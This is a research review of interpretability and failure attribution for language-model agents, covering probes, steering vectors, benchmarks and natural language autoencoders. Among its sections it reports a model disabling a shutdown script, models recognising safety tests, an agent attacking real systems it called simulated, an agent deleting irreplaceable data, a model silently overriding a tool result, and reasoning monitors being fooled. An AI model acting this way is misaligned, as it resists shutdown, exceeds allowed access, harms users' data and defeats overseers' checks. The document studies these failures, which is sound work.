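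The recovery of 0.36 is weak evidence of where in the network the cause lies. It came from restoring the residual stream at layer 27, the last layer, apparently at the position where the model predicts the word. Restoring the stream there brings back the original prediction by construction, so the recovery measures how much damage the noise did. The numbers are consistent with this, since 0.325 plus 0.360 is 0.685, and the same restoration after noise in the task description gives 0.684. The recoveries from restoring attention alone (0.075, at layer 22) or an MLP alone (0.067, at layer 21) are more informative, and both are small.

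Aghzal and colleagues point out that the experiment also doesn't show which of the action list's many properties, such as its length, its order or the labels in it, leads the model to invent elements. With the landmarks, by contrast, a researcher who knows that the name matters knows what to change.

The part of the prompt that matters also varies from step to step. In about half of the valid steps, the agent had already used the same selector text earlier in the run, so the record of past steps contained a copy of it. In those steps, noise in the list tended not to change the choice, since the model could recover the text from its own history. A researcher who studied only those steps might conclude that the list doesn't matter.

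This difficulty comes from the loop, because a single-turn question has no record of earlier actions. When the copies are exact, a researcher can manage it by searching the prompt for all of them and adding noise to each. But an agent may also restate a plan in different words, which a text search would miss.

### Comparing two runs

Patching between two real prompts requires prompts that match closely, but an agent's valid and invented actions come from different pages, tasks and histories. Aghzal and colleagues tried to create matched pairs by taking first steps where the model had chosen a valid action, removing that action from the list and running the agent again. The agent invented an element in only 38 per cent of cases and chose something else from the list in the rest.

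The paired runs then diverged. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in 28.1 per cent of pairs. The overlap between the two pages, measured as the share of all their words that appeared on both, was 0.52 at that step and rose to 0.63 and 0.67 over the next two. The paper's claim that the runs were already in entirely different parts of the website at the first of these steps is stronger than these numbers support. The paper also doesn't compare these pairs with pairs of runs that began with identical lists, which might also diverge on a live website.

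Patching is still possible at the first step, where the two prompts differ only by one missing item, but divergence rules it out at later steps. Replacing the missing item with filler of equal length would keep the positions aligned. The 38 per cent is less of an obstacle if researchers discard the pairs that do not produce the contrast, as Gong and colleagues did in their study of tool calls.

Such pairs would explain only why the model invents an element when its preferred action disappears. *When Models Decide and When They Bind* (2026) notes that in patching, the altered prompt essentially defines the task. That study used multiple-choice questions and altered the prompts in two ways, changing either the symbol of the correct answer or its content. For web agents, removing an item, adding a search box and rewording the task would also test different things.

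### Predicting and preventing the mistake

Probes gave clearer results. Aghzal and colleagues trained them at every layer and at three positions: the end of the prompt, the start of the selector and the start of the identifying text inside it. They used 1,433 actions for training and 356 for testing, with no run contributing to both sets. At the end of the prompt, before the model had written anything, a probe at layer 18 predicted with an AUC of 0.80 whether the model would invent an element, and probes at the later positions did better.

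They take this as evidence that the model is already committed to the mistake before it starts writing. But the probe may only be detecting risky steps, such as a task that calls for a search when the page has no search box, and the paper doesn't compare it with a classifier that reads only the prompt. At the start of the selector, the signal was already much stronger at layer 0, where the network has done very little processing, so the probe may be relying on simple cues in what the model has just written, such as the decision to type instead of click.

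To test whether the direction affects behaviour, they turned the probe's weights $w$ into a steering vector:

$$\hat v = -\frac{w/\sigma}{\lVert w/\sigma \rVert}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the spread of each activation value in the training data, and the minus sign makes the vector point towards valid actions. Steering at layer 17 and the start of the selector, with strength $\alpha = 40$, fixed 85.4 per cent of invented actions but broke 7.0 per cent of valid ones.

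These percentages are consistent with 35 of 41 invented actions and 9 of 129 valid ones. With only 41 invented actions, the true share fixed could be from about 72 to 93 per cent. The result is also the best of 30 combinations of position, layer and strength, although steering at layer 18 did nearly as well. The useful range of strengths is limited. Doubling $\alpha$ to 80 fixed no invented actions and broke 96.9 per cent of valid ones.

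The AUC of 0.80 and the 85 per cent come from different points in the step. Steering at the end of the prompt fixed at most 41.5 per cent of invented actions and broke 10.8 per cent of valid ones. Steering worked best at the start of the selector, when the model has already written its sentence of reasoning and chosen between clicking and typing. Steering can still redirect most actions there, so the choice of element seems to remain open until quite late.

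If the best rates held for all the agent's actions, the new error rate would be

$$e' = e(1-F) + (1-e)B$$

where $e$ is the old error rate, $F$ the share of invented actions fixed and $B$ the share of valid actions broken. With $e = 0.326$, this gives $0.048 + 0.047$, or about 9.5 per cent. Half of the remaining errors would be new ones caused by the steering. For an agent that invents elements in fewer than about 7.6 per cent of its actions, steering at every step would do more harm than good. Steering only when a probe gives a warning might avoid some of this harm, but the paper does not test it.

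An action also counts as "fixed" as long as it appears on the list, even if it is a useless click. Aghzal and colleagues do not report whether steering helped the agent complete more tasks.

### Changing the format of the list

The original list was in JSON, a standard format for structured data. Aghzal and colleagues reran the same 300 tasks with a numbered markdown list and reused the steering vector without retraining it. The probes became much less accurate, and the vector fixed fewer mistakes. The last column of the table below applies the formula above, assuming the same starting error rate in both formats.

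| Intervention | Invented actions fixed | Valid actions broken | Resulting error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 32.6% |
| Best scaling of components | 8.9% | 2.4% | 31.3% |
| Steering, JSON list | 85.4% | 7.0% | 9.5% |
| Steering, markdown list | 58.1% | 7.0% | 18.4% |

The markdown result fits 18 of 31 invented actions. Even with so few cases, chance alone would rarely produce a drop this large. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction encodes both the list's format and the tendency to invent elements.

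The timing of the steering may also explain the drop. The model writes the selector before the element's visible text in the JSON format, but after it in the markdown format. In markdown, the model may already have named a search box that does not exist by the time the vector acts, and the selector only has to match it. The markdown prompt also includes an instruction, absent from the JSON prompt, to copy the selector character for character. Steering just before the visible text would help show whether the drop comes from the format or the timing.

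### Features from a sparse autoencoder

Aghzal and colleagues also used an existing text-trained SAE with 131,072 features to look for features whose activity differed most between invented and valid actions. The top ten features mostly promoted words unrelated to the mistake. Aghzal and colleagues suggest that an SAE trained on text may miss concepts that matter only when a model acts, such as keeping track of a goal.

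However, the test covered only layer 27, chosen because patching had its largest effect there. That peak was probably to be expected, because layer 27 is the last layer and mainly produces the next token. Layers 17 and 18, where the probe and the steering vector worked, would have been better places to look for a plan.

An SAE can be trained on agents' own activity on a small scale. *Do VLAs Know They Will Fail?* (2026) trains one with 2,048 features on 500 recorded runs of a model that controls a robot, to look for patterns linked to success and failure.

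### Whether existing methods are enough

Aghzal and colleagues want new methods that can trace causes spread over many components and steps and construct comparable runs in a changing environment. They also call for a benchmark of agent failures with known causes. Without one, it is hard to check any explanation of an agent's mistake.

One reply is that existing causal tools only need more careful use, and the work of Gong and colleagues supports this. Their prompts were several hundred tokens long, compared with 10 to 30 in typical earlier studies, yet they could make clean pairs by changing a single verb. Once they adjusted its length for each kind of tool, the vector they found in programming tasks also controlled calls to web search, database and email tools in all 300 test pairs. It also stopped 93.1 per cent of calls when the request contained no explicit instruction to act.

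But clean pairs are harder to design for invented elements, which can have almost any name, whereas a tool call opens with a fixed marker. Gong and colleagues also report that a circuit reproduced the decision accurately only when it included computation spread across the network. In both studies, a single vector gave considerable control over the decision, but the decision's causes were much harder to trace. Aghzal and colleagues accept that careful experiments yield partial insights, but object that these fall short of a full explanation that someone could act on.

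Better training might also make the explanation unnecessary. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had AI agents develop training methods against ten failures, including deception and flattery. The best methods also worked on a held-out benchmark, in multi-turn audits and on models up to 4.7 times larger. None of this concerned web agents, but the approach should suit invented elements, because software can label every action by checking it against the list. The position paper objects that training can have side effects that nobody tests for. It cites research in which training a model to write insecure code led to bad behaviour in unrelated areas.

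For this mistake, there is a strong case for relying on behaviour alone. The harness already has the list, so it could reject any action not on it and ask again, or require the model to answer with an item's number. Either change would stop invented elements from reaching the website, without access to activations. The agent might still choose badly from the list, and neither change would explain why it tried to use a search box. Aghzal and colleagues add that behavioural tests can miss rare failures.

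In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's interpretability team had moved away from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks. The team now chooses a concrete safety problem, measures progress on it, and develops new methods only after simple ones have failed. Nanda and colleagues agree with much of Aghzal and colleagues' diagnosis. They write that most existing techniques struggle with complex environments and agentic behaviour, and that repeated tool calls make a model's computation much more complicated.

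In one of their examples, Gemini 2.5 Pro was working as an agent, solving maths problems at a command line, and sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. The team read its written reasoning and suspected that it was confused by two conflicting instructions, to finish the problems and to allow the shutdown. When they stated in the prompt that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied. They ended their investigation without examining any activations.

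By this standard, the web study called for new methods too soon after its circuit analysis failed. It reports no attempt to reduce the mistake by rewording the prompt or checking the output. Its steering result also fits the pragmatic view that partial understanding can be enough. Nanda and colleagues give a similar example from Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour in safety tests, partly because it recognised them as tests. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for that recognition, misaligned behaviour appeared in about 8 per cent of cases. They derived the vector from a single pair of prompts, and nobody had a full account of how it worked.

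The forum post *the pragmatic interpretability trap* objects that judging research by such results favours methods that beat simple baselines over methods that produce understanding. This might matter for the web agent, because a developer who knew only that steering fixed 85 per cent of mistakes would not have expected the figure to fall to 58 per cent with a new list format. A developer with a good explanation might have predicted the drop, although testing the vector on a second format would also have revealed it.

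Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift towards practical safety work at Anthropic, but expects methods that rely on a model's outputs and written reasoning to become less effective. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than its earlier models at solving problems without written reasoning. This is a reason to keep developing tools that read activations, though they need not recover a complete circuit.

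### What one small model can settle

This single case shows that a probe can predict a mistake, and steering can prevent many such mistakes, even when standard circuit methods leave the cause unclear. However, one case cannot establish that the agent loop is the reason the cause is unclear. The first step of a run has no history, so it is a single-turn question with a long prompt. If the responsible components and positions are just as hard to identify at that step, the prompt's length and complexity explain the difficulty better than the loop does. Aghzal and colleagues could test this with their existing data by analysing first steps separately.

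The results also come from one fairly old model with 7 billion parameters. Aghzal and colleagues cite earlier work in which even leading models invented elements when restricted to a few types of action, so the mistake is not unique to Qwen, but its internal cause might differ between models. The position paper argues that robots, tool-calling agents and coding agents raise the same difficulties, but it examines only how those agents fail, not their activations. Repeating the analysis on several model families, as Gong and colleagues did for tool calls, would show whether a late, steerable choice is common to web agents or specific to this one.

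## Finding the step and the reason behind a failed run

Software can catch an invented web element by checking each action against a list of valid elements, but no such check exists for most failed runs. If a coding agent leaves a broken program after 100 steps, an investigator has to find the step where the run went wrong before asking why the model took it. Researchers call this search failure attribution, and its aim is to identify the earliest step whose error caused the run to fail.

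### Testing whether a step caused the failure

The word "caused" makes this a counterfactual claim, a claim about what would have happened if the agent had acted differently. The direct test is to return to the step, replace the action with a correct one, let the agent continue and see whether it succeeds. One attempt is not enough, because chance affects every continuation. If $h_t$ is the history before step $t$, $a_t$ the original action and $a'_t$ the corrected one, the quantity to estimate is

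$$\Delta_t = P(\text{success} \mid h_t, a'_t) - P(\text{success} \mid h_t, a_t)$$

The sampled continuations that Kaur and colleagues used as step labels estimate only the last term.

Suppose the shop agent had stopped after its faulty edit at step 3. Either correcting the edit or running the older tests afterwards would have saved the run. Because several corrections can save the same run, the definition specifies the earliest one. By itself, though, that rule would place the failure at step 1 of almost any run, since an experimenter could insert the finished solution there. So the original action must also have been a mistake given what the agent knew, and the correction must use only information the agent could have had.

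Human labels usually come from reading the record of a run, without resuming the run. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, Rahman, Kim and colleagues (2026) had two annotators look for the first mistake in each run. A step counted as a mistake if it committed the agent to something, was wrong on the evidence available at the time, and led away from any path that could still solve the task. The annotators agreed well on the step (kappa = 0.73), but annotators can agree and still be wrong about what would have happened next.

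The last condition is a counterfactual, and the annotators can't have applied it strictly. Agents went on to solve the task in 30.5 per cent of the runs with a first mistake, so success was still possible after it. Other runs failed without any single decisive mistake, so failure attribution has no single step to identify in them.

Investigators can do better if they have the model and a full transcript. In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of incidents in which its models acted against real outside systems during security tests. The prompts described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the connection open. In one run, the agent found the name of a real company, declared it out of bounds and stopped.

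Recognising the company was rarely enough to make the agent stop, though a reader of that transcript would probably conclude that it was the cause. When Anthropic resumed the run from the point where the agent recognised the company, the agent stopped within ten actions in only 5.5 per cent of continuations. It never stopped when the investigators changed the name or other details to look fake, so seeing the original name may have been necessary. They also wrote the opening of the model's reasoning themselves. The agent always stopped after an opening that treated the situation as real, stopped in 14 per cent of cases after a neutral one, and never stopped after one that treated it as simulated.

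These continuations show that the agent's decision to stop was mostly luck, which the transcript alone could not show. They are imperfect reruns, though. When a continuation covered several steps, another Claude model simulated the tool results, and every continuation began with a history full of earlier misbehaviour.

### Asking a model to name the step

Resuming a run takes a lot of computation, so many researchers give the record to a language model and ask it where the mistake is. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, tested this on Who&When, a benchmark of failed runs by systems of one or more agents. The shorter runs average 9 steps and the longer ones 29. Zheng and colleagues compare each answer with a fixed label, though they cite a method by Ma and colleagues that checks suspected causes by intervening.

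They also trained linear probes on the activations of seven small open models. Each model processed a whole record in one pass, and the probe scored the activation at the end of every step. The highest-scoring step was the probe's prediction. The table gives the share of runs in which each method identified the labelled step. Grafting is an intervention on the model's attention heads.

| Model and method | Shorter runs | Longer runs |
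|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, prompted | 50.79% | 25.00% |
| Claude Opus 4.8, prompted | 46.03% | 39.29% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, best of three prompts | 14.29% | 7.14% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, grafting | 30.16% | 10.71% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, probe | 47.62% | 28.57% |

The percentages are consistent with test sets of 63 shorter runs and 28 longer ones. If those are the sizes, Opus 4.8 found the step in 11 of the longer runs and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7. With so few runs, the true accuracy of Opus could be between about 22 and 59 per cent, so the ranking of the two models is uncertain. On the shorter runs, Qwen's best prompt did little better than random guessing, which is right 11 per cent of the time in a run of nine steps.

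More capable models seem to be better at this task. The five commercial models that Zheng and colleagues tested scored 43 to 52 per cent on the shorter runs, compared with 8 to 22 per cent for the open models in the same comparison. They argue that larger models are not consistently better, and that is true among their open models, which are all small (0.5 to 7 billion parameters).

### How grafting works

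Because the probes did so much better than the prompts, Zheng and colleagues concluded that models contain the answer but do not express it. They use grafting to try to connect the answer inside the model to its output. The method assumes that some attention heads locate the mistake, others write the answer, and the link between them is weak.

1. The researchers look at how each head distributes its attention at the last token of the prompt, just before the model answers. They add up the attention on all the tokens of each step, and the step with the largest total is the head's vote.
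2. They compare these votes with the labels in the training set and keep up to five of the most accurate heads as "locators".
3. They calculate how much each head's output raises the score of the step number that the model actually gives, whether or not it is right. Up to five heads with the largest contribution become the "writers".
4. For a new run, the locators vote. If most of them favour step 6, for example, the researchers find the direction that raises the score of "6" above the average score of all the candidate numbers.
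5. They add that direction to the output of the writers, and the model produces its answer.

If $z_i$ is the output of writer $i$ before its final transformation and $v_i$ is the chosen direction translated into that head's own terms, the last step is

$$z_i \leftarrow z_i + \beta\,\frac{\lVert z_{\text{last}} \rVert}{\lVert v_i \rVert}\,v_i$$

where $z_{\text{last}}$ is the combined output of all the heads in the layer at that token and $\beta$ sets the strength. For step accuracy, grafting beat the best prompt for all seven models on both sets of runs. A pattern that regular is unlikely to be chance, although for Qwen2.5-7B on the longer runs the gain was only from two runs to three.

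With a large enough $\beta$, the model outputs whatever number the locators voted for, so the improvement depends on how accurate the vote is. Zheng and colleagues do not report how often the vote alone was right. If it was right as often as the grafted model, an investigator could use the vote directly, without altering the model's output.

### Whether the model knows the answer

Zheng and colleagues call the difference between the probe and the prompted model a "knows-but-won't-say" gap. The comparison is uneven because the probe learned from labelled examples and the prompted model did not. Grafting has the same advantage because its locator heads are chosen using labels, though it needs no labels for new runs.

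A probe or locator head could score well by learning simple patterns in the labels. Suppose 40 per cent of the labelled mistakes in the shorter runs came at step 2. A rule that always predicted step 2 would score 40 per cent without using the content of the records. A probe could learn such a rule because activations carry information about position, and a locator head could score well by attending to an early part of every record. Unlike Sun and Kazakov's work on tool calls, the study has no position baseline. It should include one, along with a classifier given only which agent acted at each step, since some agents may make most of the mistakes.

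The results for the smallest model add to the doubt. A probe on Qwen2.5-0.5B identified the right step in 36.51 per cent of the shorter runs, not far below the result for the 7-billion-parameter version. In a model that small, this accuracy more likely comes from a few simple cues than from a sophisticated diagnosis of another system's failure.

The choice of layer may also have raised the scores. Zheng and colleagues trained probes at two points in every layer, 56 in all for Qwen2.5-7B, but do not explain how they chose which one to report. An accuracy of 40 per cent on 63 runs has a standard error of about 6 percentage points. If they picked the probe that did best on the test runs, part of its lead would be due to chance.

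A fairer test would give the prompted model the same help as the probe, either by fine-tuning it on the labelled runs or by stating in the prompt how often mistakes occur at each position in a run. If the probe still did better, and also beat classifiers based on position and text, that would be good evidence that the model's activations contain information missing from its answers.

Even then, the information would be about other agents' run, because the model is reading their record with a question about mistakes attached, not choosing an action itself. Success here is weak evidence about whether an agent represents its own step as wrong while taking it. Every run in the benchmark also failed, and the probe always picks a step, so it has not been tested on reporting that nothing went wrong, which a monitor on a working agent would have to do most of the time.

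### First mistakes in long runs

Rahman and colleagues collected 2,518 runs on software engineering, terminal tasks and biological data analysis. Their benchmark, TRAVERSE, contains 1,423 of these runs and 44,341 labelled steps. The task is to find the first mistake, whether or not it caused the run to fail, which makes it slightly different from the task in Who&When.

Six leading models acted as judges, among them GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. At best, a judge found the first mistake in 26.8 per cent of software engineering runs and 32.3 per cent of terminal runs. Guessing would succeed about 3 or 4 per cent of the time in runs of average length, so the judges did much better than chance, but a developer who relied on one would still look in the wrong place more than two times in three. Accuracy fell as runs got longer. The judges also had trouble deciding whether a run had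 failed at all. Some flagged sound runs too often, and others missed real failures.

The labels show why it is hard to infer the original mistake from how a run ends. In 38.5 per cent of the runs with a mistake, the agent never detected it. Invalid actions were the most common kind of error, but most of them followed from an earlier mistake in reasoning or planning. This fits what Aghzal and colleagues call a trajectory-level failure in their position paper. A developer who counted error messages would therefore mostly be counting the effects of earlier mistakes. Software agents often failed to notice their mistakes but recovered because tests and error messages exposed them, whereas agents on terminal tasks more often noticed a problem but failed to recover.

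A language model, rather than a person, sorted the mistakes into 78 types and decided which were consequences of earlier ones. When a second model repeated the work, the two agreed fairly well on which mistakes were original and which were consequences (kappa = 0.64), but their agreement on the exact type was too low to rely on (kappa = 0.30).

Rahman and colleagues also report that a step is 11 to 14 times likelier to be wrong after a wrong step than after a correct one, and they take this to mean that errors spread. The ratio alone can't show that, because some runs may be more error-prone than others from the start. If 90 per cent of runs had a 2 per cent chance of error at every step and the other 10 per cent had an 80 per cent chance, the pooled ratio would be about 18 even if no step influenced the next. Sinha and colleagues provide better evidence that errors lead to more errors, because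 they planted errors in the history and kept the task the same.

Training a judge on step labels helps a lot. Scout, a judge with 4 billion parameters that Rahman and colleagues trained this way, found first mistakes more often than any of the six large models. Like the probes on Who&When, it could have learned the annotators' habits. But it also worked on scientific tasks, which were not in its training data, and it improved results on a test that does not depend on step labels. When it chose the best of several attempts by an agent, success rose from 81.8 to 90.2 per cent on Terminal-Bench and from 75.6 to 78.0 per cent on SWE-bench. This suggests that Scout can recognise good runs, but choosing between runs takes less precision than finding a step, so it does not show that Scout identifies causes.

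TRAVERSE also includes runs that passed their final check but caused harm along the way. In one, an agent ran out of disk space and deleted the largest directory it could find, which held the only copy of a long experiment. Failure attribution starts from a failed outcome, so it would miss this run.

### Putting activations into words

An investigator who has found the right step may still not know why the model took it. The model's written reasoning can leave out what mattered. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool developed at Anthropic that turns an activation into a few paragraphs of ordinary text.

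A natural language autoencoder (NLA) consists of two modified copies of the model under study. One receives an activation $h$ in place of a word and writes a description $z$. The other reads only the description and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimises the average of

$$\lVert h - \mathrm{AR}(z) \rVert^2$$

where $\mathrm{AR}(z)$ is the rebuilt activation. Both copies first practise on summaries of the text that led to each activation, because without this the descriptions are nonsense. After full training, the rebuilt activations captured 60 to 80 per cent of the variance in the originals.

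This objective does not reward true descriptions. The NLAs often made false claims about the text the model had read, such as naming a historical source that the text did not mention. Claims about the general theme were right more often than specific details, and claims that recurred over neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. All these claims can be checked against the text, but there is no such reference for a claim about what the model was planning.

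Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore tested the descriptions in other ways. Translating them into French or shuffling their paragraphs made the rebuilt activations only slightly worse, so the two copies were probably not using a hidden code. They also edited descriptions and used the difference between the activations rebuilt before and after the edit as a steering vector. In one test, the user asked for an odd number, but according to the system prompt even numbers earned a reward, and Claude Opus 4.6 almost always gave an even one. Steering with the vector from changing "reward" to "penalty" in the description produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector, so the description had captured something that influenced the choice.

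In one case from Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, the user asked Opus 4.6 to compute a sum with a code tool that testers had rigged to return 492 instead of the correct answer, 491. The model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out the answer in advance and relied on that instead of the tool's result. Attribution graphs, which estimate how much individual features contribute to an output, supported this account. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model read the sum, and they outweighed a feature for the tool's 92. Some descriptions mentioned deception, but only at the point where the model gave its answer. The researchers concluded that the model had registered the mismatch but had not planned to deceive.

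In another case, an early version of the model answered English prompts in Russian or other languages. The NLA descriptions mentioned the language well before the model used it. This led the team to suspect that some training examples paired translated questions with untranslated answers, and they then found such examples in the data. An NLA was useful here because nobody had known what to look for.

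### Unspoken awareness of being tested

A model that recognises a safety test may behave better than it would in ordinary use. Researchers call this evaluation awareness and usually detect it by looking for mentions of it in the model's reasoning. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to look for awareness that the model didn't mention. For each transcript, they took NLA descriptions at 50 random tokens of the model's output, and counted the transcript as showing awareness if a grading model found a clear reference to a test in at least one description.

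By this measure, awareness exceeded 5 per cent in 10 of 16 evaluations. In 7 of those 10, the model never mentioned a test in writing. The method also flagged two of 50 transcripts of real coding work inside Anthropic, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. With so few transcripts, the true rate in ordinary work could be as high as about 14 per cent, so evaluations only slightly above 5 per cent may not differ from it.

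No one can observe what the model takes its situation to be, so the team tested the measure by changing conditions that should affect it. Rewriting the prompts of 11 evaluations to look more realistic lowered the measure or left it unchanged, although several of the drops were small enough to be noise. Adding a steering vector for "this is a test" raised the measure, and subtracting the vector lowered it. The steering result is weaker evidence than the prompt result if the NLA read activations that still contained the added vector, because it might then have described the vector itself.

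The measure can't serve as a probability. In one evaluation where the model often wrote that it might be in a test, the NLA descriptions showed less awareness than the written reasoning did. A sample of fifty tokens from a response of several thousand can easily miss a short passage that mentions a test, and even descriptions taken right next to such a passage did not mention one. A low score is therefore poor evidence that the model has not recognised the test.

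### Explaining unwanted behaviour

Anthropic's interpretability team now carries out investigations of this kind. According to Lindsey's December 2026 update on the team's priorities, its main directions include tracing the root causes of unwanted behaviour and monitoring misalignment that a model does not put into words. This is partly because models have taken harmful actions on real systems and the company needs to explain why. Many cases are less serious. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes agents that worked around restrictions or submitted forms they should not have, with minimal effects outside the company.

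The September assessment shows how much the internal evidence contributes in practice. In the most serious run, the agent kept describing its surroundings as simulated despite strong signs that they were real. Anthropic examined 234 actions at which the agent did this, and at 44 of them (19 per cent) NLA descriptions suggested that the situation was real. A second tool measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word. It found words of doubt such as "perhaps" slightly more often in these passages than in matched ones (11.6 against 8.2 per cent of positions).

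Anthropic calls these results inconclusive on their own. A description that refers to a real web page may only identify the kind of page, without reflecting any doubt about the simulation. When the model answered follow-up questions, some descriptions suggested that it was building a justification for carrying on. But the model was writing an argument that its actions were harmless, so these descriptions may only summarise that text.

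Editing the transcript and resuming the run gave clearer answers. Shortly before the agent committed to a harmful plan, the investigators added signs that the environment was real. The model then acknowledged that it might be real in about 88 per cent of continuations, up from 11, yet it still took the harmful action roughly 45 per cent of the time, about as often as before. If the mistaken belief that the environment was simulated had been the main cause, weakening it should have changed the behaviour. The agent abandoned its original route only when the transcript included an unmistakable statement that the system was on the public internet, and in 22 per cent of those continuations it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

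The investigators used another edit to test whether the agent carried on because it had already started. They inserted a reminder that only the systems named in the task were in scope and varied how many of the model's own steps followed it.

| Steps between the reminder and the action | Continuations in which the agent stopped |
|---|---|
| 0 | 90% |
| 1 | 55% |
| 2 | 45% |
| 3 | 40% |
| No reminder | 0% |

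A few steps of the agent's own activity were enough to weaken the effect of an instruction it otherwise obeyed. This resembles the inherited goal drift that Menon and colleagues found, and it complicates failure attribution. If the accumulated history keeps the agent on the same course, correcting one late step may achieve little, and blaming the first wrong step does not explain why the later ones were so likely.

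A post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog directly tested whether interpretability tools can identify such causes. Another model had to judge, from the tools' output, whether a given feature of a prompt was driving a behaviour. The results were negative. The output nearly always described both the feature and the behaviour, which were usually visible in the transcript already, but it almost never stated that one caused the other. The correct answers came from changing the prompt and sampling the model again, and the post acknowledges that anyone able to do that could have skipped the tools.

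Resampling still requires someone to think of the right edit. With the Russian answers, for example, a description of the activations pointed to mistranslated training data, but nothing in the prompts did. Written reasoning can also mislead people or systems that rely on it. Monitors that Anthropic tested, which read an agent's reasoning after the fact, would have missed the most serious run because they, like the model, accepted its argument that everything was simulated.
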